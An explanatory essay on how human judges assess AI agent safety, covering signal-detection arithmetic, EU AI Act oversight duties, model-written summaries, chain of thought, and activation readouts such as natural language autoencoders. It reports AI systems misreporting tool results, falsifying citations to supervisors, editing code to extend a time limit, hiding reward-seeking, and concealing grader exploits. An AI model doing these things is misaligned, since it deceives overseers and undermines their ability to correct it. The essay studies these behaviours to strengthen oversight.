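# Human judges of AI safety: what they can see, how reliable they are, and how to measure it

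## What a human safety judge is asked to do

A human safety judge assesses whether an AI system behaved safely, and that verdict counts towards an evaluation or a decision. AI developers rely on these judges before and after they release a system, and European law will soon require a similar role for some uses of AI. Much of the work now concerns AI agents, which take a goal in ordinary language, plan how to reach it and carry out the plan with software tools. An agent may run code, edit files or log in to someone's accounts.

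The judge's verdict is one step in a longer process. After the system does something, a person or a program turns that activity into a *representation*, meaning whatever the judge looks at in place of the full activity, such as a transcript, a summary, a score, a chart or a readout of the model's internal states. The judge gives a verdict, and then somebody (often not the judge) acts on it by letting the system carry on, stopping it or holding back a release. Mistakes can happen at any step. If an agent deleted a customer's backups and the summary leaves that out, even a careful judge will clear the session, and a correct verdict protects nobody if the people who could act on it never see it.

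Representations of an AI system's activity exist mostly because the activity itself is too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading the log to check the answer would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute.

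The wider field calls this kind of work human oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines it as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of the same seminar. It describes oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors the result. A safety judge always assesses the risk, but how many of the other steps the same person carries out depends on the job.

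### Approving, monitoring and grading

An approver rules on an action before it happens. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that the system would ask permission before consequential actions, and the person who answers that request is an approver. Approvers can prevent harm directly by refusing, but they have little time to decide because the agent and whoever wants its output are waiting. Their weak point is knowledge, because the request shows one action, and whether that action is safe may depend on forty earlier steps. Passi and Singh report that users have no easy way to reconstruct those steps.

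A person monitoring a running system has to notice trouble while there is still time for intervention to help. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants intervention. The cues have to be available, the person has to notice them and interpret them correctly, and there must be an intervention that the person has the authority and skill to carry out. Checking a cue can take very little effort if the person knows the subject. A biologist in Passi and Singh's fieldwork checked an agent's analysis of walking fruit flies by plotting the movement of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase. If they don't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. But the plot can look fine even when the agent has shifted every label by one video frame, an easy mistake when moving data between two programming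 languages that start counting at different numbers.

A grader judges behaviour after it has finished, either in a test or in the logs of real use. The grader's time is limited by the budget rather than the agent's speed, so the grader can reread, look things up and ask a colleague. Because the session is over, the verdict can only change what happens next, for instance through retraining or a tighter limit on what the agent may do. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, to distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time.

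Judges also need to know enough about the task to assess how the agent did it, because a good result can come from bad conduct. In another of Passi and Singh's cases, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent them all. By luck, that fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the tolerance and passed until the team looked at how the agent had reached it. A more worrying example is The AI Scientist, a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A judge who saw only the finished experiment could easily miss that.

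### Ten thousand sessions a week

Suppose a developer reviews 10,000 agent sessions a week, of which 100 are unsafe. A judge who reads full transcripts flags 90% of the unsafe sessions and 5% of the safe ones. Every verdict then has one of four outcomes:

| | Judge flags it | Judge clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe session (100) | 90 hits | 10 misses |
| Safe session (9,900) | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct clearances |

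The judge's *hit rate* is 90% and its *false-alarm rate* is 5%. The *base rate*, the share of all sessions that are unsafe, is 1%. The judge wrongly flags only one safe session in twenty, but because so few sessions are unsafe, 495 of its 585 flags are false alarms, between five and six for each of the 90 unsafe sessions it finds.

If each transcript took half an hour to read, like the Magentic-One log, a week's sessions would take 5,000 hours, or 125 people working 40 hours each. Judges are therefore tempted to rely on summaries or to hurry. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

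Two judges who read the same transcripts equally well can still flag different numbers of sessions, because they may differ in *criterion*, the amount of evidence they require before calling a session unsafe. A judge who flags a session at the first odd command will catch more of the 100 unsafe sessions than one who waits for proof of damage, but will also wrongly flag more of the 9,900 safe ones. Which criterion is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and judges can't determine that from the transcripts alone.

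Calculating any of these figures also requires knowing which 100 sessions were unsafe. An invented example can simply state this, but in practice the developer needs a *reference standard*, the best available answer for each case, perhaps from a long investigation or a panel of experts. The reference standard can also be wrong. In the fruit fly example, if the laboratory had used "the final number falls within tolerance" as its reference standard, a reviewer who flagged the one-fly shortcut would have been recorded as raising a false alarm.

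### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

When people call a judge "reliable", they often mean any of three things. Judges *agree* when they independently give the same verdicts on the same cases. Some agreement happens by chance, and a measure called kappa corrects for it. A judge is *accurate* when their verdicts match the reference standard. A judge is *calibrated* when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are correct.

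Two judges can agree with each other and both be wrong. For example, suppose both read the same 50 summaries of agent sessions, written by a program that omits every deletion command. They can agree on all 50 and both clear a dozen sessions in which an agent destroyed data.

An accurate judge can still be poorly calibrated. A judge who gets 95 of 100 test cases right but claims to be only 60% sure each time is underconfident. A developer who sends every doubtful verdict for a second review will waste a great deal of money rechecking this judge's verdicts, since nearly all of them are correct.

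Calibrated judges can still disagree. For example, two judges might review the same 100 borderline sessions, each giving the right verdict on 70 and reporting 70% confidence every time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but if they never make a mistake on the same session, they give opposite verdicts on 60 of the 100.

Accuracy can also mislead when unsafe cases are rare. The judge in the running example classifies 9,495 of 10,000 sessions correctly, or roughly 95%. Someone who cleared every session without reading any would get 9,900 right. A single accuracy figure is therefore close to useless here, and the hit rate and false-alarm rate have to be reported separately.

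### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On that basis, they argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

*Causal power* means the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores what the overseer reports. In the running example, suppose the incident team has time to open only 200 of the week's 585 flags and picks them at random. It will open about 31 of the 90 unsafe sessions the judge flagged. The judge's hit rate is still 90%, but the developer acts on fewer than a third of the unsafe sessions.

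*Epistemic access* is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what to do about it. The session judge needs a transcript that contains the decisive commands, and also needs to know what the customer had authorised, which is often not in the transcript. For example, deleting a folder is routine if the customer asked for it, but may be a serious failure if they didn't.

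*Self-control* means that the person can choose any available course of action and follow through. Tedium or severe lack of sleep can remove it. Sterz and colleagues imagine a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person could not keep their mind from wandering. A safety judge has a similar job if 99 of every 100 transcripts are harmless, so a hit rate measured in the first hour may be higher than the judge's hit rate in the eighth.

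*Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. Conflicting duties are the obvious threat. A judge who also manages the release schedule delays their own project with every flag. Smaller incentives matter too. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may hold back when they doubt they can justify the override. If a judge has to fill in a form to flag something but not to clear it, their criterion for flagging will probably rise over time.

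On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective. A judge who never had access to the decisive evidence therefore isn't morally responsible for missing an unsafe session, even if the organisation formally made them responsible. The argument is conceptual, not experimental, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" open because how much is enough depends on the setting. The conditions are useful for finding out why a judge might fail, but they can't be used to estimate how many unsafe sessions a judge who meets all four will miss. A developer has to test the judge to find that out.

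### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, halt the system safely, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

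These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, the National Law Review reported. For high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

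Sterz and colleagues found causal power, epistemic access and self-control in a near-final version of the Act, but little that corresponds to fitting intentions. They also thought it odd to single out automation bias when exhaustion, poor motivation and many other biases can do similar damage. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe the division of responsibility between providers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) as asymmetric. They stress that the provider's duty is to *enable awareness* of the bias; people who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it.

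Article 14 also does not cover all three jobs above. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, in her talk in the report by Langer and colleagues, notes that it concerns oversight by someone who can intervene while the system is in use. On that reading, the Article does not require developers to have judges grade finished sessions when deciding on a release.

### Protection or reassurance

One reason to have a human judge is that somebody should be accountable for decisions that affect people's lives. Faas and colleagues give this as the ethical reason for human oversight, alongside the practical one that people can serve as a fallback when a system fails. Another reason is that calling something "unsafe" is often a value judgment about what a customer or the public would accept. Many hope that people judge such questions, and unusual individual cases, better than software does, though this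 is mostly a hope.

The third argument is that people make different mistakes from machines. Suppose an automated monitor in the running example also misses 10 of the 100 unsafe sessions. If its misses are unrelated to the judge's, only about one session will get past both, but if the same things fool both, all ten will. So the value of the human judge depends heavily on the judge not copying the machine. The evidence on whether people manage this is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught automated errors, and others in which people accepted errors or overrode correct output.

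Some researchers object that human oversight can reassure people without protecting them. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of control" in which the overseer becomes a scapegoat when things go wrong. Passi and Singh borrow the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame for a failure that others shaped. They found that the makers of the agent systems they observed tend to provide ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, but neglect the knowledge and observation users need to judge when to do so. Better agents may make this worse, because people relax around a system that is nearly always right. Their fieldwork with a single laboratory can't show how common such failures are, but the mechanism is plausible and fits the four conditions closely, because the person in the crumple zone is responsible on paper but has neither the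 causal power nor the epistemic access.

None of these researchers wants to remove the human reviewer. Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share the burden by giving the reviewer usable records, time, training and the authority to halt a process. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a given developer has done so. A company can truthfully announce that a human reviewed all 10,000 sessions even if that person had 15 seconds for each and cleared every one.

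## Choosing what the judge sees

In fifteen seconds, a judge can look at a risk score but can't read a session. Whoever sets up the review has to choose what the judge sees, and that choice limits how well even a skilled and conscientious judge can do.

The first four options below are ordered from least to most compressed. The last two, a model's stated reasoning and a readout of its internal activations, add evidence about why the system acted rather than shortening the transcript.

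| Representation | Who or what produces it | What it keeps | What it loses | Cost to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Logging software | Every recorded message and action | Internal computation and anything outside the log | Half an hour to several hours |
| Selected excerpts | A person or a search program | Exact wording at the chosen points | Links between distant steps | Minutes |
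| Written summary | Usually a language model, sometimes the agent itself | The main course of events | Whatever the writer drops or gets wrong | A few minutes |
| Risk score or chart | A classifier or another model | Rank order and trends | The reasons | Seconds |
| Stated reasoning | The model under review | The reasons it wrote down | Influences it didn't write down | Often as long as the transcript |
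| Activation readout | A second model that describes the first one's internal state | Traces of things the model never wrote | Most of the session, and any guarantee of truth | Several hundred words for each point sampled |

### Transcripts, excerpts and scores

The half hour for the Magentic-One log assumed that someone would only read it, but judging a session can take much longer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, simulated a consulting project in which one language model works through 14 linked business tasks and reports to a second model, its supervisor. A third model, the auditor, then reads the whole history and decides for each round whether the first model deceived its supervisor. To check the auditor, a human expert reviewed one history of 16 rounds, which took three hours, or about 11 minutes a round. At three hours each, the 10,000 sessions in the running example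 would take 30,000 hours a week, the full working time of 750 people.

The expert and the auditor disagreed about one round, in which the model proposed a threshold that didn't appear in the file it cited. The auditor called this falsification, while the expert considered it harmless. Settling a dispute like this requires both the report and the source file, and the main advantage of the full record is that it includes both. The model in this simulation only wrote text, but an agent with tools can misreport what a tool returned, so its log needs the tool's output as well as the agent's account of it.

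Excerpts take less time to review, but someone has to choose them, often before anyone knows where the problem is. Xu and colleagues compared their auditor with a version that was given only the single step after each stressful event, such as an investor's ultimatum. With the whole history instead of the single step, the share of rounds flagged as deceptive rose from 20% to 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 51% to 64% for GPT-4o. The average gap across four models was about 7 percentage points, which Xu and colleagues attribute to omissions and misstatements that came several turns after the event. This comparison had no reference standard, so some of the extra flags may be false alarms, and a human judge might use the extra context differently. In a separate check on 155 rounds, though, the auditor agreed fairly well with human experts (kappa 0.73).

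One of their cases shows how an excerpt can mislead. A Qwen3 model started citing files from earlier rounds without saying where they came from, and the supervisor let it pass. In the next round, the model reported that 33% of customer losses came from problems with other business software, and cited a feedback file. The file contains no such percentage, but a judge who saw only that paragraph would see a precise figure with a source.

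Scores lose much more information. In the same study, the auditor rated the severity of deception from 0 to 4. Averaged over all rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.54 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.55, so the two models would look equally bad. But Sonnet 4's deceptive rounds averaged 2.5 and Gemini's averaged 1.9, which matters a great deal if the judge worries mainly about the worst cases. A judge who sees only a score also has no way to correct it, so they can influence the verdict only by choosing the cut-off.

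### What model-written summaries omit and overstate

Written summaries seem like a good compromise, and language models can produce them cheaply, but they are riskiest when the agent under review writes them. In the consulting simulation, most of the deception consisted of false statements, and withholding information was less common. For GPT-4o, false statements made up 60% to 72% of the deception, depending on the kind of event, and withheld information made up 11% to 22%. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 21% under low pressure to 48% under critical pressure. GPT-4o's rate rose from 46% to 65% but fell to 51% at the highest level of pressure, where the model tended to respond with explicit statements about honesty.

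These figures come from a staged setting with a strict rubric, under which presenting outside information as internal counts as falsification, so they don't estimate how often ordinary status reports are false. They do show that an agent's claim to have followed the rules is poor evidence that it did. After repeated warnings about citations, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it had "internalized the requirements for sentence-level traceability" and then cited a file incorrectly in the same report.

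Anthropic found similar problems in its own models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer, so a judge who read only the report would think the tool had worked. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line to the script declaring that it had not.

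If a different model writes the summary, the agent doesn't control the wording. But that model can still leave out the one command that matters, or turn "deleted the backups" into "tidied up storage".

### The ceiling that a summary sets

It is easy to calculate how much such omissions cost. Suppose the summary omits the decisive event in a share $m$ of unsafe sessions. In the other unsafe sessions the judge sees the event and flags it at the usual hit rate, $h$. Where the event is missing, the summary looks like that of a safe session, so the judge flags it only as often as they flag safe ones, which is the false-alarm rate, $f$. The hit rate with summaries is therefore

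$$H = (1-m)h + mf.$$

In the running example, $h$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.05. If the summary omits the decisive event in 30% of unsafe sessions, then

$$H = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.645.$$

The judge now finds about 65 of the 100 unsafe sessions instead of 90. False alarms stay at 495, so total flags fall only from 585 to about 560 a week, and the developer might not notice anything wrong.

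Better judges can't make up for this. A judge who flagged every unsafe session whose summary mentioned the event would catch only 71.5% of unsafe sessions. To get back to 90%, that judge would also have to flag two thirds of the sessions that look safe, which would produce 6,600 false alarms a week. Adding more judges doesn't help much either if they all read the same summary.

The share $m$ is a share of unsafe sessions, not of all sessions. A summariser that leaves out something important in only 1% of all sessions can still have an $m$ of 100%, if its 100 omissions fall on the 100 unsafe sessions. The hit rate is then 5%. This is a particular worry when the agent writes its own summary, because it may misreport the same sessions in which it misbehaved.

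The formula assumes that judges read the surviving part of a summary as well as they read a transcript. They might do better, since a tired reader can easily miss a command on page 40 of a transcript. They might also do worse if the summary describes the event in mild language. A false assurance, such as a claim that the agent checked with the customer, could push the judge's flag rate below $f$. Summaries can also cause false alarms. If they invent a serious problem in 2% of safe sessions, and judges flag 90% of those sessions, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6.7%, which adds about 168 false alarms a week.

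To estimate $m$, a developer can take sessions already known to be unsafe, mark the decisive event in each, and count the summaries that omit it. A precise estimate needs many sessions. If 15 of 50 summaries omit the event, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%.

### The model's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this *chain of thought* often gives a judge the clearest view of what the system was trying to do. But the reasoning comes from the system under review, and the answer may not depend on it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reviews the main experiments. Models often gave the same answer after researchers cut a chain short or inserted errors. When researchers put a biased hint in the prompt, models followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning.

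Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they first showed it a formula that rewarded even numbers, it nearly always gave an even number instead and never mentioned the reward. A judge who searched the model's words for signs of reward-seeking would have found none. Small changes to the prompt altered the effect, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface, so the example is weak evidence of how often this happens.

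If the stated reasoning includes a plan to deceive the user, a judge should therefore treat that as a strong reason to flag the session. The absence of such a plan is only a weak reason to clear it.

### Natural language autoencoders

If the written reasoning is incomplete, the next step is to look inside the model. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces an *activation*, a long list of numbers that later parts of the computation use. People can't read these numbers. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the natural language autoencoder, a method for turning them into English. An autoencoder compresses something and then tries to restore it from the compressed version, which here is a short text.

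The method works as follows:

1. The researchers run the model they want to study on some text and copy the activation $h$ at one token, from one layer in the middle or later part of the model.
2. A *verbaliser*, which starts as a copy of the same model, receives $h$ in place of a word in its prompt. It writes a description, $z$, of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A *reconstructor*, a second copy that stops at the layer from which $h$ came, reads only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation, $\hat{h}$.
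4. The training program computes the squared distance between the two, $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$. It adjusts the reconstructor to make this error smaller. It trains the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as the reward, so descriptions that allow a better reconstruction become more likely.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text turned to gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this starting style. So a readout sounds fluent and insightful partly because those summaries did, and a judge can't tell from its tone whether it is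 accurate.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Scores are about 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. The score is calculated by comparing lists of numbers, not by checking the text's statements, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of them are true.

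Many of the sentences are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbaliser invents details at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description also damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any single claim. All these checks concern claims about the text the model was reading, and nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's intentions is true.

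For this reason the team treats a readout as a source of hypotheses and looks for other evidence. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the readouts suggested that, long before replying, it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The team searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language. In the rigged-tool case, the readouts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate method that traces which internal features influence an answer supported this.

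The most relevant use for a safety judge is detecting when a model treats a situation as a test without saying so. The team took readouts at 50 random tokens in each transcript and marked the transcript "aware" if any of them indicated awareness. This method marked more than 5% of transcripts as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the models had never mentioned a test. It also marked two of 50 ordinary coding sessions as aware, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. But on a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, the written reasoning revealed awareness more often than the readouts did, apparently because the 50 tokens missed the relevant passage. The researchers say these percentages are useful for comparing conditions but shouldn't be read as the probability that the model believes it is in a test.

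Readouts also take a long time to read. Fifty of them, at about 500 tokens each, would take a person over an hour, more than twice as long as the Magentic-One log. In the awareness study, a language model graded them instead, after two of the researchers had checked 186 by hand and agreed with it 97% of the time. A judge who receives such a grade is exposed to errors in both the readout and the grading. Generating readouts also takes a lot of computation, and the team considers it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. However, developers may not need a new autoencoder for every small update. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that one can be reused on lightly modified versions of its model, with a noticeable loss only for the largest model tested.

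### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is more fundamental than invented details. A text can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without correctly describing what the activation does. They imagine a readout which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state. The second, which a safety judge would care about, may add nothing to the reconstruction. If so, a developer could delete it without changing the score. A false account of the state's purpose would also score just as well if its wording produced the same reconstruction.

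Some experimental evidence supports this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear classifiers were better than the system at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the reconstruction score is still the main criterion users of these autoencoders apply.

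The best evidence on the other side comes from steering experiments, in which researchers change an activation and watch what the model does. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the readout suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the readout to describe a mouse and cheese instead of a rabbit and carrots. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the end of the line. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

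This could just mean that adding something mouse-like to a model makes it say "mouse". The second experiment, which used the odd-number task, avoids that problem. The researchers changed only the description of the reward, so that even numbers now brought a penalty. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the increase was larger than when they made a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't tell the model to give an odd number, so it must have affected the answer through something the model used in making its choice.

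Šekrst and Geld accept that this state influences the choice, but deny that the experiment shows what kind of state it is. It could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and all three could respond to the edit in the same way. That is, the model may react to the added activation much as it would to a new sentence in its prompt.

Their argument succeeds against the reconstruction score but is weaker against the case studies. The steering experiments show that at least some words in a readout correspond to things that affect behaviour, which a label alone wouldn't guarantee. But this evidence comes from the steering, and the reconstruction score would have been the same without it. A judge who receives an ordinary readout has the score and the text, but usually no experiment.

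The disagreement matters most for hidden awareness and deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that their awareness measure fell when they made test prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards awareness. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registers artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. This is a good objection to the realism experiment but a weaker one to the steering experiment, because the team derived the steering direction from two matched prompts, only one of which included a statement that the model was being tested. Still, a model can represent the idea of a test without believing that it is in one.

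Researchers can test readouts more firmly on a model with a planted secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated investigator a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its grading system and to conceal that it did so. With readouts, the investigator could find the underlying cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. This is encouraging, but as Šekrst and Geld point out, a model in real use has no planted secret to check the readout against.

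They propose that a readout show the part that identifies a state separately from the part that claims to explain it, and mark any explanation that hasn't passed an intervention test as a hypothesis. The readout should also display the known rate of false claims, as a minimum for the error rate on claims that nobody can check. These changes would matter a lot for a judge, because the public presentation encourages a literal reading. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Someone who takes this literally may clear a session because no bad thoughts appeared in the readout.

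### Activation oracles

An autoencoder produces a general description, but a judge often has a specific question, such as whether the agent knew it lacked permission. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to take activations and a question in English as input and answer in English. They used about a million training examples, some asking about the instructions a model had received, some asking yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asking the oracle to predict nearby words.

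Researchers tested the oracles on models with deliberately hidden knowledge. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a test with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The oracles did better on both tests, but they were still wrong too often to decide a safety question by themselves.

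Oracles also tend to answer even when they lack good evidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026), they were correct on between 17% and 65% of samples. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure of confidence was how often the answers agreed when the same question was asked twenty times. A judge should see that level of agreement alongside the answer.

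The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle made up an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. Simple rewording also raised or lowered scores by about 10%. Some correct answers add little to what the judge could learn from the transcript, because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns, an oracle can infer the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that.

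In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a different training target, predicting the results of interventions, which comes closer to what Šekrst and Geld want. For example, the researchers replace an activation from a sentence about Paris with one from a matching sentence about Rome, and the explainer has to say how the output will change. A false claim about what the activation does can then count as an error. However, creating the training data requires running many such interventions, and the questions are much narrower than "was this agent trying to deceive the customer?"

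### Testing a representation

A developer can measure how much a representation reduces judges' accuracy by testing it on them. The developer first assembles cases with a reference standard that doesn't depend on the summary. The sample needs a much higher share of unsafe cases than normal traffic, because a random 200 sessions from the running example would include only about two unsafe ones.

The developer then randomly assigns judges to read either the full record or the summary of the same cases. All judges answer the same question and use the same definition of "unsafe". If judges could choose what to read, the more careful ones might choose the full record. No judge should see a case in both forms, because they would remember it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar comparison, in which a language model must identify facts about a document from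 either the text itself or a few activation readouts.

If summaries lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, judges may be flagging fewer cases overall. If only the hit rate falls, the summaries probably omit evidence. A fall in the hit rate from 90% to 65% should be clear with 100 independent verdicts on unsafe cases in each group, but reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes nearly 700 in each.

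The comparison should also include reading time. Suppose a summary takes three minutes to read, a transcript takes half an hour, and the developer can pay for 500 hours a week. Judges could read all 10,000 summaries and find about 65 unsafe sessions, or read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find about nine. So a summary that omits a lot can still be the better choice for monitoring at scale. For a release decision that depends on 50 test sessions, reading every transcript takes only 25 hours, so there is little reason to accept the information lost in summaries.

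A third group of judges should get the summary and access to the underlying record. This is probably the best arrangement for most reviews, but how well it works depends on when judges open the record. If they open it only when the summary looks suspicious, they will clear up many false alarms but recover almost none of the omitted events. If they open a random fifth of the transcripts, the hit rate rises from 65% to about 70%. A better trigger is something the summariser didn't write, such as a list of every deletion, payment and permission change that a program extracts directly from the log. The test should record which transcripts judges opened and for how long, because access to the record can't improve the hit rate if they don't use it.

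## Training people to read an unfamiliar signal

A judge can have the decisive evidence on the screen and still fail to recognise it. Some people learn to recognise difficult signals very well. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Other professionals gain decades of experience and great confidence but very little skill. Before training safety judges, a developer needs to know which of these results to expect.

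### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman held opposite views of expertise. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly, while Kahneman had studied errors in intuitive judgment. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition and that people acquire it only under two conditions. The situation must offer valid cues, which have a stable relationship to what is happening or what will happen next, and people need long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

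Long-range political forecasting does not meet the first condition. Highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, probably because the events are too complex for anyone to predict.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. Researchers call a setting like this "wicked", because experience in it makes people more confident in a mistaken belief.

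People can also be skilled at only part of their job. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

### What judges can learn on the job

Some safety judgments have good cues. If a customer has forbidden an agent to delete files and the log contains a deletion command, a judge can easily learn to connect the command with the rule. Intentions are much harder to judge. A false figure in a report may be a lie or a mistake, and the text can be identical in both cases. Activation readouts might offer better cues, but judges would get no feedback on most claims about intentions.

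Cues can also disappear when the model changes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes one way this might happen. Tired overseers approve plans that sound fluent, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training then produces more confident summaries that are easier to skim. If a judge has learned that vague summaries often hide problems, and training removes the vagueness but not the problems, that lesson becomes useless or even harmful. This is a prediction from a position paper, which doesn't measure how often it happens.

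The second condition is an even bigger problem. In the running example, a judge who spends half an hour on each transcript reads 80 a week, and an average of 0.8 of them are unsafe. If the developer replaces the model every four months, the judge sees about 14 unsafe sessions from each version and misses one or two. The incident team investigates flagged sessions, so over those four months the judge might hear about nearly 70 false alarms. Nobody investigates the cleared sessions, so the judge probably never hears about the misses. The easiest way for the judge to hear about fewer mistakes is to flag fewer sessions, which means missing more of the unsafe ones.

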